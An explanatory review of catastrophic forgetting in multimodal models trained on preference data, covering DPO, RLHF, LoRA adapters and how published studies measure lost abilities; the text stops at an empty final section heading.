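# Catastrophic forgetting when multimodal models are trained on preference data, and the effect of adapters

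## What are catastrophic forgetting, preference training and adapters?

Catastrophic forgetting is a marked loss of an ability that a model had, caused by training it for something else. It can happen in the last stage of training multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In this stage, developers use preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers, labeled to show which is better. They do this to make the model more helpful or less likely to invent objects when it describes a photograph, but the training can also cause forgetting.

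To save memory, many teams do this training through an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. It is hard to tell from published experiments whether freezing the model's weights protects old abilities or the adapter only delays their loss. Few experiments combine preference data, a multimodal model and a comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning, which may change every weight of the model or of a chosen component.

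### Why new training can damage old abilities

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Training adjusts those weights in small steps to lower the error on the current examples.

A single linear unit can show how forgetting happens. Suppose it has weights $w$ and outputs $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$. A training step on a new example changes the weights from $w$ to $w + \delta x_{\text{new}}$, where $\delta$ is a small number. This shifts the output for an old input by $\delta\,(x_{\text{new}} \cdot x_{\text{old}})$. The old output therefore changes unless the two inputs are orthogonal, and the training error doesn't reflect the change because the old example is no longer in the data. Large networks are far from linear, but their training error omits the old examples too. In their survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) trace forgetting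 to this omission, because without the old data, training lacks the constraints that the data would have placed on the weights. They use "vertical forgetting" for the loss of general knowledge as a model moves from broad pretraining to narrower stages, which is the kind at issue in preference training.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, calling it "catastrophic interference", in neural networks trained on one task after another. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) built what was to their knowledge the first evaluation of forgetting in such models. They prompted each model to name the object or digit in a picture and used GPT-3.5 to judge the reply. They then trained LLaVA, a widely used open model, on one set of pictures and tested it on others. After three passes through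 MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 56.71% to 7.03% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

That number depends partly on how the replies were scored. One of the wrong replies, to a picture of an airplane, was "The airplane is 8." The model had evidently recognised the airplane but had also picked up the habit of answering with a digit. When Zhai and colleagues instead matched each reply to the nearest label, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell far less, from 68.10% to 61.95%. Even with this scoring, training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST from 46.13% to 12.78%, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer categories, from 44.87% to 6.06%.

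Those runs used an adapter on the language model, so forgetting can happen even with an adapter. They don't show whether adapters reduce forgetting, because the team lacked the resources to fine-tune the whole language model for comparison. The study trained the model to reproduce given answers and used no preference data. A little training sometimes improved accuracy on other datasets. One pass over CIFAR-10, changing only the layer that connects images to text, raised accuracy on miniImagenet, another set of photographs, from 14.12% to 34.90%.

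### The parts of a multimodal model

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and returns text. Zhai and colleagues describe LLaVA as having three parts. An image encoder $g$ turns the image $X_v$ into a set of visual features, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A projector, here a single matrix $W$, converts those features into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, $H_v = W Z_v$. The language backbone, an ordinary language model, takes these vectors and those of the text prompt and produces the answer.

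The backbone uses the same weights to process a picture of a receipt, a question about the total, and a plain-text algebra problem. Training it on preferences about image descriptions therefore changes the weights it uses for algebra. Freezing the image encoder does little to help, since the encoder stayed frozen in all the LLaVA experiments above and the answers still got worse.

A unified multimodal model uses shared weights to answer questions and generate images. One example is Chameleon, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions as a mixed-modal system. Image generation is one more ability that such a model can lose. Preference training on its written answers may change the images it generates, and training on images may change its answers.

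### The order of training and what the last stage can cost

The usual sequence starts with a language model, which developers pretrain on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then connect an image encoder and carry out visual instruction tuning. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a model to reproduce given answers, applied to questions about images. For a prompt $x$ and a given answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it raises

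$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns under its current weights $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Preference training comes last. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the division of labour: instruction data teach the model to carry out a task, while comparisons help where several answers would be valid and people like some of them better.

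When the last stage begins, the model has already learned many things that the preference data may not cover. It has text skills from pretraining, such as arithmetic, coding and translation. It has visual knowledge from instruction tuning, such as how to read a chart or tell two breeds of dog apart. It may also have preferences from an earlier round, such as refusing dangerous requests, because developers often build on a backbone that has already been trained as a chat assistant. A new round aimed at accurate image descriptions could weaken any of these.

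The available preference datasets cover a narrow range of tasks compared with what the model can already do. The seven multimodal datasets that Nguyen and colleagues list are mainly meant to reduce invented details, make answers more helpful or improve safety. RLHF-V, in which people corrected the false segments of image descriptions, has 5,733 pairs. SPA-VL has 100,788 samples covering six domains of harm. MM-RLHF is broader, with 120,000 comparison pairs on images, video and safety, and took 58 annotators and experts two months. Human judgement is expensive, so four of the seven datasets rely on other models to rank or score the answers.

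### Training on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of the two main methods. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a text-only model. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team used them for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives a score $r(x, y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to raise the scores of its answers.

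A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a language model that chases its score without restraint can end up with strange text that scores well. RLHF therefore charges the model for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model from which training began. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

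The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$ and answers $y$ that the model itself produces. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model's answers in the range where the reward model is accurate, and it stops them from collapsing into a single high-scoring pattern. Neither reason concerns protecting unrelated skills, and the formula averages only over prompts in $D$.

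The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the RLHF objective. For any reward $r$, the best possible model under that objective has the form

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply up the answers with high reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

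$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The standard model of human comparisons, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that people prefer one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the two language models. Write $h(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when training has made the answer more probable and negative when it has made it less so. The loss is then

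$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{h(y_w) - h(y_l)\}\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which for a vision-language model means the image and the question together. The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ in the dataset $D$. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference and $\beta$ is the constant from the KL penalty. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

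At the first step, the model in training and the reference are identical, so each ratio is 1 and each logarithm is 0. The bracket reduces to $\log \sigma(0) = \log \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the loss starts at $\ln 2$, about 0.693, for any data and any $\beta$.

From there the loss falls as the gap between the two log-ratios widens. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and the preferred answer becomes twice as probable as under the reference and the rejected one half as probable, the loss on that pair is about 0.626. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer fell to half its reference probability and the rejected one to an eighth, so a falling loss does not guarantee that preferred answers have become more likely.

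DPO has spread widely because it takes fewer computing resources to run than RLHF. Xiao and colleagues count four models in memory for classic RLHF and two for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO fitted preferences on text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters, and did not compare adapters.

### The alignment tax

Researchers often call the side effects of preference training an "alignment tax", meaning the loss of general ability when a model is trained to behave as people prefer. The phrase originally had a wider meaning. Wiktionary dates its first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry lists a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky whose title describes the tax as added development time. In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape*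 (2019), Rohin Shah defined the tax as "extra technical cost for safety", which would include more than lower test scores.

The narrower sense began with experiments on language models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared text-only models with and without a long prompt of fourteen conversations featuring a polite and helpful assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. The smaller models' loss is a tax and the larger models' gain a bonus, but the loss is not forgetting, because the prompt changes no weights and the old performance returns when the prompt is removed.

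Ouyang and colleagues found losses in performance that did come from changes to the weights. After RLHF, their models scored below the original GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these losses, and the contractors liked the answers as much as before. This fits the explanation above that forgetting happens because old data is missing from training. The experiment used preference data but no images or adapters.

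The baseline matters when comparing such results. Ouyang and colleagues measured the drop in performance from the pretrained model, whereas Xiao and colleagues define the alignment tax as a drop from the SFT model. If visual instruction tuning has already made a model worse at arithmetic, the first method attributes that loss to alignment as a whole and the second leaves it out. The second method is therefore better for measuring the effect of preference training.

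### LoRA

The most common adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a way to avoid storing a complete new copy of a large model for every task. Full fine-tuning may replace a weight matrix $W$ with any other matrix of the same size. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds a correction to it:

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The product $BA$ is therefore the same size as $W$, although both factors are smaller. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before. A DPO run with LoRA therefore also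 begins at a loss of 0.693.

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning does. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in a language model, holds 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights LoRA trains as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. At rank 16, that is $16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$ weights, or 0.78% of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 4 to some of the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another, in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

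"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" measured how well adapted models did the new task. On a set of language-understanding tests, the small RoBERTa model averaged 87.2 with LoRA, which trained 0.3 million weights, and 86.4 with full fine-tuning of all 125 million. These models were text-only and weren't trained on preference data, and scores on a new task are a poor measure of how well a model still does the old ones.

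LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged, so anyone who keeps the adapter can always subtract the correction $BA$ and recover the original model. But getting the benefits of preference training requires leaving the correction on, and then inputs from earlier tasks also pass through $BA$ as well as $W$. The low rank of $BA$ limits the directions of the change it makes, but not the size of that change.

Experiments have to show whether adapters protect against forgetting, and an adapter that appears to do so may either reduce forgetting or only delay it. If it reduces forgetting, a model trained with it should keep more of its old abilities than a fully fine-tuned model that has learned the new preferences equally well, and this advantage should last as training continues. If it only delays forgetting, the advantage should shrink with more steps, a higher adapter rank or further rounds of training, until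 both models have lost about the same amount.

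## How is forgetting measured, and what can be mistaken for it?

The usual measure of forgetting is a subtraction. Researchers choose tests of abilities that the training data do not cover, average the model's scores on them before training, and subtract the same average after training:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_k^{\text{before}} - s_k^{\text{after}}\big).$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on test $k$, and $K$ is the number of tests. A positive result means a loss, though some papers reverse the sign. Units also vary, so a fall from 50% to 40% may be reported as a loss of 10 percentage points or of 20% of the original score.

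Measured forgetting depends heavily on which tests go into the average. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 30 benchmarks before and after SFT and DPO. After training on legal data, one 80-billion-parameter model scored 16.4% lower on tasks in several languages, but 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions. The last two tests alone would have shown no forgetting. These are relative changes, and the models handled only text.

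### Counting questions instead of averaging them

An average can also hide changes within a single test. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. After training it gets 70 right again, but 12 questions it used to answer correctly are now wrong, and 12 it used to miss are now right. The difference in score is zero, but a user who relied on the model for one of the 12 lost answers is worse off.

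Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question. Their measure of forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They count gains separately. In the example, forgetting and gains are both 12%.

Lucky guesses inflate both counts. To correct for them, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. A random pick is wrong $k-1$ times for every time it is right, so a model with accuracy $a$ owes about $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of its score to luck. With four options, the 30 wrong answers in the example imply 10 lucky ones, which means that the model really knew 60 answers. Some lucky answers will turn wrong after training even if the model has forgotten nothing. The correction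 estimates their share and subtracts it:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\Big(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{after}}\big),\; 0\Big).$$

In the example the subtracted term is $0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.03$, so the corrected loss is 9%. The corrected gain is also 9%. (For a fall from 80% to 70% with no gains, the formula gives 8%, although the paper's worked example has about 6%.)

This correction is rough. If training changed nothing and the model guessed again on the 40 questions it didn't know, three quarters of its 10 lucky answers would turn wrong. That is 7.5 questions on average, but the formula allows for only 3. Real models may also repeat the same wrong answer, which would produce fewer changes than random guessing. In the conference version of the paper, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared the corrected measure with a stricter count that included only questions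 on which two runs of the same model agreed. The two measures correlated closely, so the correction seems good enough for comparing models, but not for taking a loss of 1% or 2% literally.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of language models, where each pair is one model before and after a stage of training. The table shows some of the corrected results from 2025 as percentages of all questions.

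| Kind of training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
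| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Further pretraining on one subject caused modest losses and few gains elsewhere. Base models usually gained more than they lost from instruction tuning or reasoning training, especially in mathematics. Training an existing chat model to reason caused little loss when the dataset was small. With large datasets the results varied widely, and models trained on a narrow subject such as code tended to lose more. Larger models usually lost less. In the s1.1 family, the loss fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion.

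Gains can hide losses in real models too, as they did in the invented example. During instruction tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 8.0% of the questions and gained 8.9%, so its average barely changed. Losses also varied by subject. Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% in the category that Harmon and colleagues call "culture", although that category has only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

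These results come from text-only language models, and the study did not isolate the effect of preference training or compare adapters with full fine-tuning. Its method can be used to study multimodal preference training, but its results are only indirect evidence about the effects of that training.

### When a changed answer format looks like forgetting

A model can answer wrongly and still have the knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues gave coding models an ordinary chat prompt, the models often put their answers inside code, where the scoring program couldn't find them. A prompt with a few worked examples removed much of the apparent forgetting. The model that called an airplane "8" in Zhai and colleagues' study had a similar problem. One way to detect this is to count how often a model replies with a class label from its training data when the prompt asks for something else.

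Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, studied this effect in vision-language models. They used SFT without preference data and included a LoRA run among their comparisons. Their main model was LLaVA-OneVision with a 7-billion-parameter language backbone. They trained it on five tasks in sequence: naming birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clock faces. They made one pass through each dataset, for a total of 107,910 examples. After each task, they tested the model on eight other benchmarks, including questions about charts, documents and science.

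When the whole model was trained, its average on those eight benchmarks went from 76.4% to 76.5% after the bird task, then dropped to 62.7% after the counting task. It recovered to 73.9% after training on medical images, without any rehearsal of earlier material, and fell again to 65.5% after the clock task. Pathology questions are unlikely to have retaught the model to read charts and documents, so most of the ability it seemed to lose after counting was probably still there.

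Zhu and colleagues suspected that training on counting had taught the model to answer everything with a number. They had the model caption 100 images and recorded, at each position in the caption, the highest probability it gave to any of 38 number tokens. The average rose sharply as the model learned to count. Across training methods and stages, higher number probabilities went with lower scores on the eight benchmarks (rank correlation −0.84). One model trained on counting captioned an image "There are 2 photos in the photo." After training on the medical questions, the number probabilities fell and ordinary captions returned.

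The correlation alone would be weak evidence, since both quantities change during training. The team therefore varied which parts of the model were trained. In each layer of the language backbone, attention matrices select and combine information from the image and the text. Two feed-forward matrices then detect features in the result, and a third, the output matrix, turns those features into changes that influence the next word. If a shift in output causes the losses, freezing the output matrix should reduce them. The table gives averages over three orderings of the five tasks, in percentage points.

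| Part trained | Gain on each new task | Change on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Language backbone | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention matrices | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| All feed-forward matrices | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward matrices except the output matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |

The models in the last two rows learned almost equally well, but freezing the output matrix cut the loss from 15.7 points to 2.1. Training only the attention matrices reduced the loss even further, but the model learned about seven points less than it did when the whole backbone was trained.

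Two other models showed the same broad pattern, though the team trained them in only one task order. In Qwen2.5-VL, training the whole backbone lowered the average on the eight benchmarks by 24.6 points, while training only the attention matrices raised it by 0.6. LLaVA-NeXT did worse with both methods, losing 35.9 points with whole-backbone training and 7.7 with attention-only training.

Answer format does not explain all of the decline. After training on medical questions, LLaVA-OneVision scored 2.5 points lower than it had at the start, and a test for number words can't detect other kinds of shift. The study also didn't try preference training, which might change a model's tone or answer length rather than push it toward bare numbers. A lost ability and a changed format both give the user bad answers, but if the model still has the ability, a clearer prompt or a little varied training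 may correct them.

### Four checks on a claim of forgetting

Before-and-after comparisons have to use the same starting model. Thede and colleagues found that SFT left Llama models 13.5% below their original score for following instructions. When DPO followed SFT, the final score was 1.7% below the original. The DPO-trained model therefore shows a small loss compared with the original model, but a clear gain compared with the SFT model that DPO started from.

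It is easy to measure forgetting against the wrong starting model. Harmon and colleagues list OpenMath2 among the models built from a chat model, and its 28.8% loss is the largest of any trained model in their tables. But the starting scores in its table are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 base model in every category the two tables share, so the loss seems to cover all training since pretraining. Comparing two finished models from different developers is riskier still, because their backbones and earlier training data may also differ. A disputed comparison involving LLaVA-RLHF, an early vision-language model trained with RLHF, raises this problem.

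Training must also have changed the model enough to put its old abilities at risk. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training only the projector lowered performance on the eight benchmarks by just 1.3 points, but the model also learned very little. After all five tasks in the default order, its accuracy on clocks had risen from 1.1% to 1.9%. Harmon and colleagues tested INTELLECT-2, a language model, after large-scale reinforcement learning. It went from right to wrong on 1.3% of the questions and from wrong to right on 1.4%. They suspect that the training had left the model largely unchanged, since it had barely improved even at the mathematics it trained on.

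How far the weights move is poor evidence of learning. Harmon and colleagues measured this distance for two 7-billion-parameter models that started from the same chat model. OpenThinker's weights moved by 1.8% of their original size and OpenThinker3's by about 20%, yet OpenThinker lost 12.6% of the questions and OpenThinker3 only 8.4%. A falling DPO loss isn't sufficient evidence of learning in preference training either, because the loss can fall while the preferred answers become less likely. Better evidence would be improvement on new examples of whatever the preference data were meant to teach, such as describing a picture without inventing objects. If an adapter forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less, a gentler training run may explain its advantage.

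Preference training can raise or lower a model's score by making its answers longer or shorter, even if the model recognizes what is in an image as well as before. Suppose a photograph contains ten objects. One model names eight of them and invents three more, while another names five and invents none. A judge who rewards detail may prefer the first description, but the second does better on a count of invented objects.

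Such shifts in length are common. Thede and colleagues found that SFT on legal data reduced a measure of verbosity by 39.3% in Gemma models and 35.8% in Llama models, while DPO reduced it by at most 6.7%. They did not measure whether judges favored longer answers, and the developer may have wanted shorter ones. An evaluation of preference training should therefore report answer length alongside quality and include some questions with short, fixed answers. It should also report both the total number of invented objects and the rate per object mentioned, since shorter answers can reduce the total.

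Finally, measured forgetting can depend on the order of tasks, so a single order can be misleading. In the default order, full training of LLaVA-OneVision ended 10.9 points below the starting average. The mean loss over three orders was 27.4 points, which implies that the other two averaged a loss of about 36. Testing only the default order would have understated the mean loss by more than half. Order affects the result because the model performs worst right after training on counting and partly recovers after the next task.

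Random variation matters most when the differences are small. Harmon and colleagues ran each test with at least three random seeds, which control the randomness in how a model generates its answers. OpenThinker's loss in the "culture" category was 13.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so a difference of two or three points there would mean little. Thede and colleagues also used three seeds for each evaluation. Repeating an evaluation shows how much one trained model's score varies, but not how the result might change if the model were trained again. To measure that, researchers have to repeat the training with new seeds, and preferably with different data and a different starting model.

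## Does preference training make vision-language models forget?

In the main published comparisons, preference training has usually caused little forgetting in vision-language models, and it has often raised scores on tests it did not target. Most losses have been a few points on particular skills, such as reading text in photographs or writing complete radiology reports. But this evidence has two large gaps. Nearly all the experiments tested the trained model only on tasks with images or video, so a loss of arithmetic or coding ability could have gone unnoticed, and none compared an adapter with full fine-tuning.

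### A small preference dataset that repaired a chat model

Li, Lin and Pei (2024) framed the question in an early study, *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, which started from damage done before any preference training. They compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies to text-only questions out of ten. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 6.57. After visual instruction tuning had turned it into LLaVA, it scored 5.99, lower than a Vicuna half the size (6.17), even though LLaVA's tuning data included about 40,000 text-only examples.

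Li and colleagues then tried to undo the loss with preference data about images. They collected 5,084 questions, half about scientific graphs and half from a dataset meant to discourage models from describing objects that aren't in the image. LLaVA wrote four answers to each question, and Google's Gemini model rated every answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. For DPO, they used the answer with the highest total score as the preferred one and an answer that scored at least two points lower as the rejected one.

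Three other methods used the same questions:

- Standard SFT trained LLaVA on answers that it had not written itself.
- Rejection sampling was SFT on the best-rated of LLaVA's own four answers.
- SteerLM was SFT on LLaVA's own answers with Gemini's ratings added to the prompt, so that a user can later ask for a highly rated answer.

In the table below, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench have open-ended questions about images, and GPT-4 grades the answers. POPE has questions about whether a given object is in a picture, and MMBench has multiple-choice questions about images. The last two columns show text-only tests. AlpacaEval is the percentage of the model's replies that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older GPT-3 model.

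| Model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | – | – | – | – | 6.57 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B (starting model) | 36.3 | 73.1 | 85.9 | 67.4 | 5.99 | 79.3 |
| After standard SFT | 36.5 | 63.7 | 85.0 | 65.4 | 5.01 | 50.2 |
| After SteerLM | 35.2 | 67.0 | 87.8 | 65.1 | 5.70 | 68.8 |
| After rejection sampling | 38.0 | 70.6 | 88.3 | 67.6 | 6.22 | 74.9 |
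| After DPO | 41.2 | 79.1 | 87.0 | 66.8 | 6.73 | 86.4 |

After DPO, the model scored higher than Vicuna on both text tests, although every training prompt included an image. Only its MMBench score fell, by 0.6 points. Li and colleagues report that MMBench has 4,700 questions, so a score near 67% has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The drop is therefore too small to count as forgetting, though counting the individual answers that changed might have revealed some forgetting that is not visible in the average.

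Five thousand questions about images are unlikely to have retaught LLaVA how to handle text. It seems more likely that Vicuna's abilities had survived visual instruction tuning and that LLaVA had learned a worse way of answering. Li and colleagues offer much the same explanation, which also fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on medical images restored LLaVA-OneVision's scores on charts and documents. However, the recovery on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval may partly reflect longer answers, because GPT-4 grades both benchmarks and may favor longer replies. Li and colleagues did not report answer lengths.

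An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the preferences account for only part of the gain. To check Gemini's ratings, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some randomly chosen pairs and trained again. MT-Bench fell from 6.73 with no swaps to 6.35 with a quarter of the pairs swapped, 6.26 with half and 5.99 with three quarters. With half the pairs swapped, the labels no longer indicate which answer is better, yet the model still scored 0.27 above the original LLaVA. Either training on these pairs helps a little regardless of the labels, or MT-Bench scores vary by about that much from run to run (each benchmark was run only once). Either way, the preferences themselves explain closer to 0.5 points of the gain than the full 0.74.

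### Why supervised fine-tuning did so much worse

Standard SFT on the same questions lowered MT-Bench by almost one point and AlpacaEval by 29. The DPO and SFT runs also differed in other ways, so the difference in how well they preserved old abilities can't be attributed to the training method alone.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.0004 for SFT and 0.00005 for DPO. Steps eight times as large can do more damage whatever the loss function. The source of the answers also differed, since LLaVA wrote the DPO answers but not the SFT answers. Li and colleagues attribute the SFT answers to Gemini in one passage and to the source datasets in another.

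Rejection sampling helps to separate these two differences, because it used the same settings as SFT, including the learning rate, but trained on LLaVA's own answers. It scored 6.22 on MT-Bench, 1.2 points above SFT's 5.01. This is some evidence that on-policy data (answers sampled from the model being trained) causes less forgetting. It isn't a complete explanation, since SteerLM also used LLaVA's own answers and ended below the starting model on both text tests, and rejection sampling lost 4.4 points on AlpacaEval.

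DPO also benefited from tuning, while the SFT-type methods simply used the settings from LLaVA's original instruction tuning. Li and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings for DPO on 1,000 samples and kept the one that scored best on LLaVA-Bench. Because they also report results on LLaVA-Bench, DPO's score of 79.1 there is probably inflated. MT-Bench was not used to choose the settings, but it is similar to LLaVA-Bench in that GPT-4 grades open-ended answers.

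LLaVA scored 73.1 before DPO, and after DPO its scores in the search ranged from 59.1 to 77.4. Two of the eight combinations lowered the score by more than 12 points. Both used the higher learning rate and averaged the log-probabilities over the length of the answer, whereas standard DPO sums them.

Li and colleagues used LoRA at rank 128 for all four methods and did not fully fine-tune a model for comparison, so none of these results can be credited to the adapter. The SFT run does show that LoRA at this rank does not always prevent a large loss in performance.

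### Did RLHF cost LLaVA seven points?

Li and colleagues also compared their DPO model with LLaVA-RLHF, which scored 60.1 on MMBench. LLaVA-1.5 scored 67.4, so they concluded that RLHF had lowered the score by 7.3 points, a much larger alignment tax than DPO's 0.6 points.

But LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+, not LLaVA-1.5. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) created LLaVA-SFT+ by adding about 122,000 examples, adapted from existing human-annotated datasets, to the original LLaVA recipe. Their own scores from before and after RLHF look quite different.

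| Test | 7B before RLHF | 7B after | 13B before RLHF | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 52.1 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| POPE (F1) | 82.7 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |

Li and colleagues used the same 60.1 that appears in this table. At 13 billion parameters, RLHF had raised LLaVA-SFT+'s MMBench score by 2.6 points. LLaVA-1.5 was 9.9 points ahead of LLaVA-SFT+ before RLHF and 7.3 points ahead afterward, so the supposed tax is what remained of a difference between the two starting models.

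Sun and colleagues did find small losses elsewhere. The 7-billion-parameter model fell by 0.7 points on MMBench, and both sizes lost about a point in F1 score on POPE. F1 drops when a model misses objects that are in the image, and the POPE loss seems to reflect more cautious answers more than worse visual recognition. The annotators had prioritized avoiding invented details, and after RLHF the 7B model answered "yes" to 41.8% of the questions, down from 47.1%. Accuracy averaged over POPE's three sets of questions barely changed, falling from 83.1% to 82.9% at 7B and from 84.1% to 83.8% at 13B.

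The design of the reward mattered more than these small changes suggest. When Sun and colleagues used ordinary RLHF with a 13B reward model, the 7B model's MMBench score dropped from 52.1 to 48.9. With their final method, it dropped only to 51.4. That method gave the reward model captions and other facts about the image, and also rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Because MMBench is a multiple-choice test, practice with that format may explain some of the smaller drop.

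Sun and colleagues expected RLHF to do no general damage to larger models. Results from two model sizes are weak evidence for that, particularly because the 13B model also received higher-resolution images. All their RLHF runs used LoRA at rank 64, so the effect of the adapter is unknown here too.

### Broader data and broader tests

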